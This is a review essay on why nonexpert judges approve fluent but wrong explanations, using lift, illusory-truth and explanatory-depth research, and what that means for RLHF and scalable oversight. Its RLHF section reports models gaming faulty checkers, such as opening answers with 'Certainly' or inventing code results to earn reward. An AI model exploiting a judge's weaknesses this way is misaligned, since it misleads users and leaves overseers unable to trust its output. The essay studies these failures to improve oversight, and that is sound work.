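# Why nonexperts approve fluent but wrong technical explanations, and what that means for overseeing AI

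## Judging an explanation one cannot check

Most readers of a technical explanation lack the training, equipment or time to test it, so they judge it by how easily it reads, whether it leaves them feeling that they understand, and how technical and complete it looks. Philosophers treat this as a problem about trust in experts, and psychologists as one about how people form judgments. It has also become a practical problem in AI, because developers train language models partly on human approval, and the people judging an answer may be less able than the model to answer the question correctly.

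A popular account of how aeroplane wings work is fluent but wrong. Air going over the wing's curved top has farther to travel than air going underneath, and supposedly must move faster because the two streams have to meet again at the back edge. By Bernoulli's equation, which links the speed of a fluid to its pressure, the faster air has lower pressure, and in this account the difference in pressure lifts the wing.

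The explanation is wrong, although its steps connect and its vocabulary is correct. Nothing makes the air flowing above the wing reach the back edge at the same time as the air below. According to NASA's *Equal Transit Theory Interactive*, assuming that it does gives a speed far too low to account for the lift that wings produce. Holger Babinsky, an engineer at Cambridge, filmed pulses of smoke passing a wing section, and the air above left the back edge before the air below reached it. In the University of Cambridge's *Airflow across a wing*, Babinsky complains that the false explanation appears in textbooks, on television and in manuals for pilots. About 95% of the school audiences at Babinsky's lectures have heard it, but only a handful know that it is wrong.

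NASA attributes the appeal of the equal transit time explanation of lift to how much of it is true. Air does move faster over the top of a wing, and its pressure is lower there. The false premise, that air takes the same time to pass above and below the wing, appears among these correct statements. Wild (2021) notes in *On the Origins and Relevance of the Equal Transit Time Fallacy* that the over-simplified treatment of fluids that predicts equal transit times also predicts no lift.

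Suppose a student pilot reads this account in a manual. The student has no wind tunnel and cannot solve the equations of airflow. Yet a paper aeroplane flies well with flat wings that are equally long across the top and bottom, and stunt pilots fly upside down. Anyone can see that these facts count against the explanation once somebody mentions them, but the manual gives the student no reason to think of them.

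### Deferring to experts

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that people in the student's position should usually defer to experts, and that doing so is rational. A layperson B can have good reasons to believe that an expert A has good reasons to believe a claim. B's reasons are evidence that A has done the necessary inquiry, not evidence for the claim itself. B's belief can be rational even if B cannot repeat the inquiry, weigh its results or understand them. Otherwise, most beliefs in a complex culture would be irrational, and its members would become less rational as the culture learned more. Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig cites a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom could not have said where a given number in it came from.

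Hardwig accepts that a layperson who does not know what counts as a good reason in a field cannot reliably tell who is an expert in it, and that clever questions will expose only the more obvious quacks. Asking other experts for a ranking means relying on those experts too. The layperson can raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can judge whether they are any good. The layperson can still ask whether the expert is lying, has an interest in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig concedes that when the best experts disagree, the layperson must either suspend belief or settle the matter on nonrational grounds.

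The student pilot did roughly what Hardwig recommends, and the manual was wrong. Hardwig allows for this, since a nonexpert can have good reasons to trust an expert whose own reasons for a claim are not good. How safe it is to defer therefore depends on how well somebody further up the chain has done the work.

### Goldman's novice and the two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, was less pessimistic about cases where experts disagree. In the "novice/2-expert problem", a novice hears two supposed experts contradict each other and must decide which one to trust more, but has no opinions of their own in the field worth relying on. Much of what the experts say is "esoteric", meaning that the novice cannot tell whether it is true. Other statements are "exoteric", meaning that anyone can check them, like the observation that paper aeroplanes fly.

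Goldman distinguishes two ways an argument can give a novice reason to believe its conclusion. In *direct* argumentative justification, the novice has grounds for accepting the premises and for thinking that they support the conclusion. Novices usually lack such grounds when the premises are esoteric. In *indirect* argumentative justification, the novice infers which expert knows more from how they argue. Suppose one expert answers every point the other raises, and the other never answers in return. The novice cannot assess the answers, but the pattern is some evidence that the first expert knows more and is therefore more likely to be right.

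That involves two inferences, and a speaker's manner can distort the first. Goldman thinks quick, smooth replies are weak evidence, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can seem well informed just by being polished. He also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it. Training a model on human approval similarly rewards a convincing manner.

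Goldman lists five sources of evidence: arguments, agreement from further experts, appraisals by "meta-experts" (including credentials), evidence of interests and biases, and track records.

Agreement is worth less than it looks. Let $X$ and $Y$ stand for two experts' each believing a hypothesis $H$. The weight of their joint testimony is a likelihood ratio, which splits into two factors:

$$\frac{P(X,Y\mid H)}{P(X,Y\mid \neg H)}=\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\neg H)}$$

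If the second expert is equally likely to follow the first whether $H$ is true or false, the last factor is 1 and the second opinion adds no evidence. Ten manuals that copied the equal-transit story from one textbook without checking it give the student no more evidence than the textbook alone. In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption and that the principle is not true in general, but agrees that deciding by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea.

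Information about an expert's interests is easier for a novice to get and use. Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Track records may be the best source, because novices can sometimes check a claim later that only experts could assess when it was made. Few people can work out the date of an eclipse a century ahead, but on the day anybody can look up and see whether the astronomer was right. However, novices seldom have the particular expert's record in front of them, and Goldman calls his final verdict "decidedly mixed".

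A person reading an AI model's answer often has less to go on than Goldman's novice. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a user typically reviews one model's answer, so no rival exposes its weak points. Asking more models helps less than their number suggests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a finding that nine leading models acting as judges were worth about two independent votes, because they tended to make the same errors. The user is left with the explanation itself, which is the evidence that good writing can most easily make look stronger than it is.

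### Measuring judgment

A *nonexpert judge* is a person or a weaker AI model who must decide whether an answer is right without being able to work out the answer alone. To find out whether an explanation helps such a judge, one has to measure whether it makes the judge more accurate separately from whether it makes the judge agree more often.

In a hypothetical test, a judge reviews 100 answers, 50 right and 50 wrong. Without explanations, the judge accepts 40 right answers and 20 wrong ones. After reading persuasive explanations, the judge accepts 45 right answers and 30 wrong ones.

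| Measure | Definition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | share of all answers that the judge accepts | 60% | 75% |
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that are correct | 70% | 65% |
| True positive rate (recall) | share of right answers that the judge accepts | 80% | 90% |
| False positive rate | share of wrong answers that the judge accepts | 40% | 60% |
| Precision | share of accepted answers that are right | 67% | 60% |
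| Discrimination | true positive rate minus false positive rate | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The answers were the same with and without explanations, but the explanations led the judge to accept five more right answers and ten more wrong ones, which made the judge less accurate. Anyone who tracked approval alone would conclude that the answers had improved.

Statisticians call this form of discrimination Youden's index. A perfect judge scores 1. A judge who accepts everything scores 0, and so does one who rejects everything, even though the latter has a false positive rate of zero. A negative score means the judge accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

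Accuracy can mislead when most answers are right. If the same judge sees 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and accepts each kind at the same rates as before, persuasive explanations now raise accuracy from 78% to 85%, although the judge is just as bad at telling right from wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, balanced the problems in their user study for a similar reason. If the AI is nearly always right, people who trust every answer look like good judges.

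### When the verdict trains the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns such verdicts into training data. It has three steps.

1. People compare outputs. They see two or more responses to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. A *reward model* learns their choices. This is a separate model that gives each response a score, and developers adjust it until the responses that people preferred tend to score higher.
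3. The language model trains against the reward model. It produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring kinds of response more probable.

The reward model can score far more responses than people could read. In this basic form of the method, truth affects the result only through the choices in step 1. Raters who know the subject will mark errors down. Raters who do not will sometimes prefer a clear wrong answer to an awkward right one, and the reward model can learn that preference along with the sensible ones. (A comparison is not quite a verdict of "right" or "wrong", but preferring the wrong answer has the same effect as a false positive: the error earns the reward.)

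Judging explanations gets harder as models become more capable than the people who rate them. Researchers call the general problem *scalable oversight*. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as making effective use of limited human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues in 2022 stressed supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. More raters or more hours would ease the shortage of attention in the first definition, but would do little about the shortage of knowledge in the second if none of the raters can find the error. Methods for helping weaker judges, such as having two models debate in front of them, have made progress in limited settings, but the same paper reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

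Accepting a wrong answer (a false positive) does more harm in training than in ordinary reading, because a rater's approval trains the model to give similar answers to all its users, rather than leaving one reader with one false belief. When a rater rejects a right answer (a false negative), the model misses a reward, but it can often still get that reward by wording the answer differently.

The clearest evidence for this asymmetry comes from automated checkers, programs that mark a model's answers during training. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small language models on sums with decimals and put deliberate faults into the checker. When the checker flipped verdicts at random, or rejected right answers in a certain format, the models learned more slowly but reached a similar level in the end. Accepting wrong answers did more harm. When the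 checker passed answers that were merely close to the right one, the model soon earned a reward nearly every time and stopped improving. When it passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word, and its arithmetic stayed mostly sound but levelled off below what training with a fault-free checker achieved. When the word was "python", the model began writing snippets of code with invented results. Gupta and Joshi report that its success rate fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

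Not every false positive does this kind of damage. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) modelled training with an unreliable checker and found that wrong answers die out if the checker's Youden's index is above zero, though more slowly than with a perfect checker, and take over if it is below zero. The judge in the worked example, with an index of 0.30, would still be usable for training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) supports this with real software tests that let some faulty programs through but still favoured correct ones on average. Training did not amplify those errors in three families of models.

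Much therefore depends on whether the judge's error rates stay constant. Rad and colleagues' basic result gives the direction of learning only for the error rates at a given moment. If a judge accepts wrong answers because of some feature of the writing, and the model can learn to produce that feature, the false positive rate can rise during training. In the worked example, the judge accepts 90% of right answers, so training would start to favour wrong answers once the judge accepted more than 90% of wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude across their 58 studies that whether a model can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the checker makes it. For a human judge, the counterpart of "Certainly" would be some quality of prose that leads the judge to accept an answer whether or not it is true, and the simplest candidate is readability.

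## How ease of reading raises judged truth

*Processing fluency* is the felt ease of reading, hearing or thinking about something. *Processing Fluency as the Source of Experiences* (2002) distinguishes *perceptual* fluency, the ease of identifying what is on the page, from *conceptual* fluency, the ease of working out what it means. Either kind of fluency can make a claim seem truer.

In *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, Schwarz (2018) lists five things people consider when deciding whether a claim is true: whether it fits what they already know, is consistent and plausible, has supporting evidence, is accepted by other people, and comes from a credible source. People who know the subject can check each of these, but those who don't may instead rely on how easy the claim feels to understand, since claims that are consistent or that many people repeat are usually easy to understand.

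### From ease to belief

Suppose the student pilot from the earlier example reads about equal transit times in a well-produced manual. The account is short, clearly printed and familiar from school, so it is easy to read. The student has only a vague sense that the reading is going well and doesn't notice why. Because the student is thinking about wings, not typography or school, the ease seems to come from the explanation itself, which makes the explanation seem right.

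Many features of a text or a voice can make a claim easier to process and so make it seem truer. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists the contrast between letters and background, the legibility of handwriting and fonts, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) adds repetition, rhyme and coherence, and reports that people seem unable to tell different sources of ease apart.

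If this account is correct, anything that makes a claim easier to read should make it seem truer, and the effect should weaken when readers think the ease comes from something other than the content. Psychologists have tested both predictions.

### Repetition, colour and long words

The oldest evidence concerns repetition. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, had students rate how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true or false, in three sessions two weeks apart. The statements were plausible, but few students were likely to know the answers. They included the true statement "Lithium is the lightest of all metals" and the false claim that the capybara is the largest marsupial (it is a rodent). Some statements were repeated in every session and others were not. Ratings moved toward "true" for the repeated statements,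 whether they were true or false, and stayed level for the rest.

People tend to judge repeated statements as truer than new ones, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia up to 27 times and asked a week later how truthful it seemed. Ratings kept rising with repetition, but the second encounter raised them more than any later one. In their smaller experiment, with up to nine showings, repeated statements averaged 4.49 on a six-point scale and new ones 3.76. In *The trajectory of truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr found the effect immediately, a day, a week and a month after people first saw the statements, but it shrank as the delay grew.

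A 2010 meta-analysis of 51 studies by Dechêne and colleagues estimated how much repetition raises the judged truth of a statement. The effect was 0.39 standard deviations when comparing ratings of the same statements before and after repetition, and 0.50 when comparing repeated statements with new ones. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) analyzed 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they estimated an effect of 0.37, which they call small, with wide variation between studies.

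Repetition is an imperfect test of fluency because people may remember a claim and take that as a reason to believe it. Reber and Unkelbach cite evidence that repetition also raises judged truth for statements people do not recognise. They also describe an experiment in which Begg and colleagues told participants that everything a male voice said was true and everything a female voice said was false, or the reverse. Participants later judged statements from the "false" voice true more often than new ones. They had apparently forgotten the warning, while the statements remained easy to process.

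Even so, fluency may not fully explain how exposure affects judged truth. *Illusory implications* (Mikell and Powell, 2025) reports three experiments in which reading one statement changed how true people thought a different statement was, when one implied or contradicted the other. One pair consisted of a false claim that no US astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion of 1986 and a true claim that the shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003. The two claims share few ideas, so reading one should do little to make the other easier or harder to process. Mikell and Powell conclude that exposure can change what people believe, as well as how easy a sentence feels.

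Changing the colour of the print can make a statement easier to read without repeating it. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) had 229 undergraduates judge 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white screen, some in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. The students judged the easier statements true more often than chance, and the harder ones at about the chance rate. The difference was only about 0.13 standard deviations, roughly a third of the effect of repetition, so legibility alone appears to have little effect on a single judgment.

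Wording can also affect how true a statement seems. Reber and Unkelbach describe a study in which people judged "Birds of a feather flock together" more accurate than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly". Oppenheimer (2006) took longer texts, including graduate school application essays, and replaced ordinary words with longer synonyms from a thesaurus. Readers thought whoever wrote the wordier versions was less intelligent, and the difficulty of reading accounted for much of the effect. Because readers judged the writers rather than their claims, the study is only indirect evidence about judged truth. It does show that needless complexity can count against a writer, although technical language can also look like a sign of expertise.

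### Whether knowledge protects

Fluency can raise judged truth even when readers have knowledge that contradicts a statement. Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, checked what their participants knew and found that repetition raised judged truth even for statements that contradicted this knowledge, such as a claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal. They then compared two models of the judgment. In one, people search their memory and rely on how easily they process the statement only if they find nothing. In the other, people can judge by that ease before they use what they know. The second model fitted the answers better.

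That conclusion is now in dispute. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) refined both models, applied them to seven existing data sets and found that they did about equally well. In a new experiment with 198 people, repetition raised acceptance of true statements by 0.37 standard deviations, plausible falsehoods by 0.25 and implausible ones by 0.17. A model that put knowledge first fitted these results much better. In a second experiment, participants saw a hint before each statement. For the statement that a helicopter is an aeroplane without an engine, a useful hint was that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. Useful hints made people far better at telling true statements from false ones than irrelevant hints did, but did not reduce the effect of repetition.

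Telling people to think about accuracy is of little use when they lack the knowledge to check a claim, as nonexperts often do. The magazine The Psychologist describes studies that tested whether rating a statement's truth on first reading protects people from the effect of repetition later. It did not help with obscure falsehoods, such as the claim that Garfield was the twenty-first US president.

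### When ease is a good sign

Reber and Unkelbach defend using fluency to judge truth. They adopt Goldman's standard that a belief is justified if the process behind it produces true beliefs more often than chance. Speakers mostly try to say what they think is true, so most statements people have come across before are probably true. If so, people who believe familiar statements will be right more often than if they guessed.

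In one experiment, 71 students rated as true about 59% of the statements they had seen half an hour earlier. Suppose people judge 100 familiar statements, 90 of which are true, and accept 60% of both the true and the false ones. They will accept 54 true statements and 6 false ones, and reject 36 true ones and 4 false ones, so they will be right 58% of the time.

This defence is weaker than it seems, because the people in the calculation accept 60% of true statements and 60% of false ones. They don't distinguish true from false at all, and they beat chance only because most of the statements are true. Fluency can help a judge find errors only if true statements are easier to process than false ones.

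There are reasons to think that fluent statements are often more likely to be true than others. The Great Pyramid has one true height and many possible false ones, so people are most likely to hear the true figure repeatedly. True statements are also consistent with each other, and Reber and Unkelbach cite experiments in which people found coherent sets of words easier to process than incoherent ones. A reviewer of their paper gave a hypothetical example in which only one in 1,000 possible statements is true, and a third of true statements are fluent but only one in 1,000 false ones. A fluent statement then has a 25% chance of being true, 250 times the chance for statements in general. Reber and Unkelbach acknowledge that there is little research on how closely fluency and truth are correlated outside the laboratory.

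An invented example shows how the cue works for technical explanations, and how it can stop working. Let $R$ stand for a right explanation, $W$ for a wrong one and $F$ for one that reads fluently. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(R\mid F)=\frac{P(F\mid R)\,P(R)}{P(F\mid R)\,P(R)+P(F\mid W)\,P(W)}$$

Suppose that half of all explanations are right, and that 80% of right ones and 40% of wrong ones read fluently, perhaps because people who understand a subject tend to explain it more clearly. Then

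$$P(R\mid F)=\frac{0.8\times 0.5}{0.8\times 0.5+0.4\times 0.5}\approx 0.67$$

Knowing that an explanation is fluent raises the chance that it is right from 50% to 67%. An explanation that reads badly has only a 25% chance of being right. A reader who knows nothing about the subject will be correct 70% of the time by accepting every fluent explanation and rejecting the rest.

If a machine writes the explanations and 95% of both the right and the wrong ones read fluently, fluency no longer helps distinguish them, and the chance that a fluent explanation is right returns to 50%. A reader who still approves only fluent explanations will approve 95% of them instead of 60%, while accuracy falls from 70% to 50% and discrimination falls from 0.40 to zero. Wrong explanations only have to be as fluent as right ones for this to happen.

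### When readers discount ease

The effect of fluency depends on what readers are used to. Stump, Rummel and Voss (2021), in *Is it all about the feeling?*, cite work by Dechêne and colleagues that found a truth effect only when easy and difficult statements appeared together. Reber and Unkelbach report that ease has the most influence when it is unexpected, as when an easy statement follows several harder ones. A reader who sees only polished answers may therefore stop treating polish as a sign of truth. But a rater who compares two answers to the same question, as in RLHF, sees any difference in ease directly.

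People also rely less on ease when they have another explanation for it. Stump and colleagues falsely told some participants that images flashed too briefly to notice might affect their feelings. Repetition then had a smaller effect on those participants' judgments. In Oppenheimer's last experiment, the text was hard to read because the printer was visibly low on toner. Readers stopped holding the difficulty against the author, and even overcorrected. But good prose is not as obvious a cause as faint print, so when an explanation reads easily, the reader has no particular reason to attribute the ease to anything except its content.

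The link between ease and truth can be reversed. In an experiment by Unkelbach, described by Reber and Unkelbach, participants first saw statements whose truth they knew. For some participants, all the easy-to-read statements were false and all the hard ones true. These participants then trusted unfamiliar claims more when they were hard to read, and this reversal carried over to repeated statements. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) found the link harder to reverse. People were slower to learn that repetition signalled falsehood, and what they had learned from colour contrast did not carry over to repetition. In both studies, participants learned because they knew which training statements were true. People who read technical answers they can't check seldom get such feedback.

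The evidence is mixed on whether making text harder to read counters this effect by getting people to slow down and think. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* (Fort and Shulman, 2024) cites a study that asked how many animals Moses took on the ark, in which more people noticed that it should have been Noah when the question was in a difficult font. Another well-known experiment found that people solved more trick mathematics problems in hard-to-read type, but Meyer and colleagues (2015) pooled it with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on how many problems people solved. *Processing of veracity cues* (Antes, Schwan and Huff, 2025) notes that where difficult type does seem to help, it may do so by looking unusual and attracting attention.

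### More acceptance or worse discrimination

If fluency makes a judge accept more statements of every kind, the false positive rate goes up, but discrimination may stay where it was. Hasher and colleagues' results look like this, since ratings rose for true and false statements alike. The usual way to separate the two is *signal detection* analysis, which measures discrimination as

$$d'=z(\text{true positive rate})-z(\text{false positive rate})$$

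where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. A separate figure measures *bias*, the general tendency to answer "true" or "false".

Fort and Shulman used this method with 1,019 people. Some read an article on technology regulation, in either plain or difficult words. Others had to name either two technology leaders (easy) or eight (hard). Everyone then judged 20 statements, 8 true and 12 false. People rated the easy tasks as easier, at an average of 4.85 out of 7 against 3.71 for the hard ones. But ease barely changed how well they told true statements from false ones ($d'$ was 0.98 after easy tasks and 0.99 after hard ones) or how far they leaned towards answering "true" (bias was −0.26 and −0.29). People who found the task easier felt better able to understand current events, and those who felt better able were slightly better at spotting falsehoods. Since Fort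 and Shulman asked about this confidence only after the test, doing well may have caused it.

The feeling of ease in this experiment came from an earlier task rather than from the statements themselves. The experiment is good evidence that a general feeling of ease does not make people gullible, but it does not test what happens when a false statement is itself well written. It also does not cover the situation in the invented example, where readers judge the same way as before but get worse at telling true statements from false ones because easier statements are no longer more likely to be true.

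Nearly all of this research uses single statements, often trivia. Antes and colleagues point out that experiments on visual fluency mostly change the colours of isolated sentences or headlines. An explanation is longer and has parts that a reader can compare, so a contradiction between them might reveal that it is wrong. But the parts can also seem to lead naturally from one to the next, and the reader may think they now understand how the thing works.

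## How an explanation can feel understood when it is not

The *illusion of explanatory depth* is people's belief that they understand how something works in more detail than they can explain. Most adults use zips regularly and will say they know how one works. When asked to describe how the slider joins the two rows of teeth, many find they can't.

### Rating, explaining and rating again

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) named the illusion in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* and measured it with a procedure that later researchers have often adapted. Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe the phases of that procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow*.

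1. Participants learn to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rate how well they understand the workings of 48 items, such as can openers and zips.
2. For four of the items, they write out how the thing works, step by step, as a chain of causes without gaps.
3. They answer a question about each mechanism that they can only get right if they understand it.
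4. They read an expert's explanation.
5. They rate their understanding again on the same scale.

People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain something than they had before. In two of Rozenblit and Keil's studies, the drop was about 0.49 standard deviations. Other researchers have since found this effect in children, and in adults rating their understanding of anything from household devices to government policies.

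After people are asked to show what they know, their ratings of their own knowledge drop more for mechanisms than for other kinds of knowledge. Rozenblit and Keil's participants overestimated themselves less when the task was to name capital cities, tell the plot of a film or say how to cook pasta. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, note that people who describe how to make chocolate chip cookies do not lower their ratings at all afterwards. Someone trying to recall a capital city knows at once whether a name has come to mind, and someone who has cooked pasta has been through every step. An explanation of a mechanism has no clear end point, because one can nearly always ask how a given step works. Technical explanations are mostly about mechanisms, so they involve the kind of knowledge that people are worst at assessing in themselves.

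### Where the feeling comes from

Psychologists do not agree on what causes the illusion. The traditional account is that people mistake knowing the rough causal outline of a thing for knowing how it works in detail. Someone who knows which natural disasters are associated with climate change may feel they understand climate change without knowing how greenhouse gases interact with infrared light.

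People may also confuse what a device does with how it works. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, asked 329 students how well they understood 41 devices. Half the students saw ordinary pictures, and half saw the parts, such as a stapler in six pieces or a car with its engine exposed. Average ratings were 5.37 out of 7 with the ordinary pictures and 4.22 with the parts showing, with a clear difference for every device except the spray bottle. In a second experiment without pictures, true-or-false questions about mechanisms also produced lower ratings than questions about use. Seeing a device's parts can hardly reduce what someone knows about it, so the students who saw ordinary pictures were probably rating, in part, how well they could use the devices.

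This confusion can't be the whole cause, because people also overestimate how well they understand earthquakes and tides, which have no function. Rozenblit and Keil thought the confusion contributed only a little, and only for devices.

Another proposed cause is that people treat knowledge they can easily look up as their own. Fisher and colleagues reported in 2015 that access to the internet inflates people's estimates of their own knowledge. Zemla and Corral cite this line of research and a finding that people feel they understand a phenomenon better when told that scientists understand it. They also describe an experiment in which people who watched a video of a pilot landing a plane became more confident that they could land one safely, although a professional pilot called the video "100% useless".

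Someone reading an explanation can access the knowledge even more easily than someone with a search engine. While the text is in front of them, they may struggle to distinguish what they understand from what they have just read.

The evidence for social pressure is less consistent. In earlier studies, Gaviria and Corredor found a larger illusion for topics that people thought they ought to understand. Their 2024 experiment with 255 students did not show this effect.

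### A physics lesson with the wrong physics

Rozenblit and Keil measured what people thought they knew before any teaching. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022), in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, tested what happens after people receive a wrong technical explanation. They had noticed that some popular physics videos teach well-known errors. One German channel introduced force by saying that a car has a lot of it, as though an object could store force. By June 2021, the video had nearly 600,000 views, 7,441 likes and 153 dislikes.

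In physics, a force on an object accelerates it, and an object can keep moving at a constant speed with no overall force on it. Everyday experience seems to contradict this, because a bicycle slows down when the rider stops pedalling. Friction slows the bicycle, but many beginners conclude that moving things contain force and stop when it runs out.

Kulgemeyer and Wittwer made two physics videos, one correct and one teaching a misconception. In the correct video, a golf ball stops because of friction, while in the other it stops once it has used up its stored force. Both videos had the same drawings, narrator and closing exercise, lasted a little over two minutes, and had similar scores on a readability formula.

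The participants were 149 first-semester students training to be primary school teachers in Germany, 115 of whom had taken no physics in their last three years of school. They were randomly assigned to watch either the wrong video (69 students) or the correct one (80 students). Before and after watching, they took a multiple-choice test in which each question had two answers that fitted the correct physics and two that fitted the misconception. They also said how far they agreed with ten statements, for example that the video was scientifically correct, that they understood what force means in physics, and that they did not need to learn more about it.

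| Average result | Wrong video | Correct video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct physics, before and after (0 to 1) | 0.48, then 0.50 | 0.45, then 0.63 |
| Misconceptions, before and after (0 to 1) | 0.34, then 0.65 | 0.33, then 0.35 |
| Belief of understanding (1 is strongest, 5 weakest) | 1.66 | 1.71 |

Students who watched the incorrect video learned almost no correct physics, and their misconception score nearly doubled, but they believed as strongly as the other students that they had understood. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had predicted that their belief would be stronger, because the misconception fits everyday experience. A study of this size could have missed a small difference, but the published averages and spreads make a true difference of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

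A wrong explanation only has to be as convincing as a right one to fool a judge. If these students had approved or rejected videos based on how well they felt they understood them, they would have passed right and wrong ones about equally often, and their discrimination would have been close to zero. The same is true in the invented example, where right and wrong machine-written explanations read equally well.

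The experiment has limits as a model of a rater's job. Each student saw only one video, whereas raters in RLHF choose between answers. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer suspect that viewers might prefer the misleading version on a site like YouTube, but they have not tested this. The students may also have trusted the video because researchers had shown it to them. Finally, everyday experience makes this particular error attractive, so a wrong account of something less familiar might be less persuasive.

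### Whether expertise removes the illusion

The students were beginners, but trained people can also overestimate what they understand. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which university graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday topics, such as how wifi works. Having once studied a subject may leave people sure they still understand it.

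In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) argue that working scientists are subject to such illusions too. They list nine overlapping kinds, including the belief that the best experts fully understand something even if one doesn't, and the belief that one knows the cause of something because a model predicts it well. Another is the belief, held by someone receiving an explanation, that whoever gave it understands the matter and has got it right.

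In one of their examples, somebody in the 1690s asked Isaac Newton which of three outcomes with dice was the most probable. Newton calculated the right answer but gave a faulty explanation for it, one that would have produced wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem. A judge who could check only the answer would have had good reason to approve the explanation too.

Shiffrin and colleagues also discuss aeroplane wings. Engineers' mathematical models of wings work well, but some of the people who build the models admit that they can't explain them. Other experts reply that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, already provide the understanding. Shiffrin and colleagues are unpersuaded, and point out that manufacturers still test their designs in wind tunnels.

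Even simple statistics can mislead people who use them regularly. In Canadian data from the 1970s, French-speaking families had more children on average than English-speaking ones, both in Quebec (1.80 against 1.64) and in the other provinces (2.14 against 1.97). Nationally, they had fewer (1.85 against 1.95), because families were smaller in Quebec, where 85% of French-speaking families lived but only 6% of English-speaking ones. A researcher who saw only the national figures could write a satisfying explanation of why English speakers had larger families, even though they had smaller ones both in Quebec and in the other provinces.

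These cases show that scientists can have the illusion, but give little indication of how often they do. In a reply titled *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) accepts that every explanation is incomplete but questions whether that means scientists generally suffer from illusions. Scientists who treat theories as provisional and try to refute them are aware of the limits of what they know. Heck recommends using formal models to expose false understanding, whereas Shiffrin and colleagues think a model's precision and good predictions tend to strengthen the illusion. Both could be right, because scientists discover a gap in their understanding when a model fails a test but can overlook one when it passes.

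### Explaining before judging

Since trying to explain a mechanism makes people feel they understand it less well, an obvious remedy is to have judges try it before they give a verdict. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, tested whether the exercise also changes people's opinions. They asked 198 Americans about six policies, such as a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. After explaining how two of the policies would work, participants lowered their ratings of their own understanding from 3.82 to 3.45 out of 7. Those who had stated their positions beforehand also became slightly more moderate. Their average distance from the neutral midpoint, on a scale from 0 to 3, fell from 1.41 to 1.28.

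In a second experiment, some participants gave reasons for their position instead of explaining the mechanism, and their positions did not change. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that people can draw reasons from values or hearsay without knowing much, but they have to confront what they don't know when they try to explain a mechanism.

The effect on opinions has not replicated. FORRT's replication record for *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* lists two published attempts to repeat the findings and classes both as failures. The first, by Crawford and Ruscio in 2021, included three replications with 306, 405 and 343 participants. People again said that they understood the policies less well after explaining them, but their positions stayed as extreme as before. The second, *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker,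 Zhang and Cheng, 2024), studied 5,139 people in Hong Kong and found more extreme positions among those who had explained the policies. A political position depends on values as well as on beliefs about how policies work, so a verdict on a technical answer might be easier to shift. Still, these results suggest that people can admit to understanding less without changing their minds.

The lower ratings also seem to reflect a general loss of confidence, so people cannot tell from them where the gap in their knowledge is. Meyers and colleagues had people rate their understanding of six things, explain one of them and then rate all six again. Trying to explain how a zip works lowered people's ratings of how well they understood zips, but also of how well they understood helicopters and, in another experiment, how snow forms. Other participants copied out a description of a room instead of explaining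 anything, and their ratings fell too. In one experiment their ratings fell by about half as much, which suggests that explaining does have an effect of its own.

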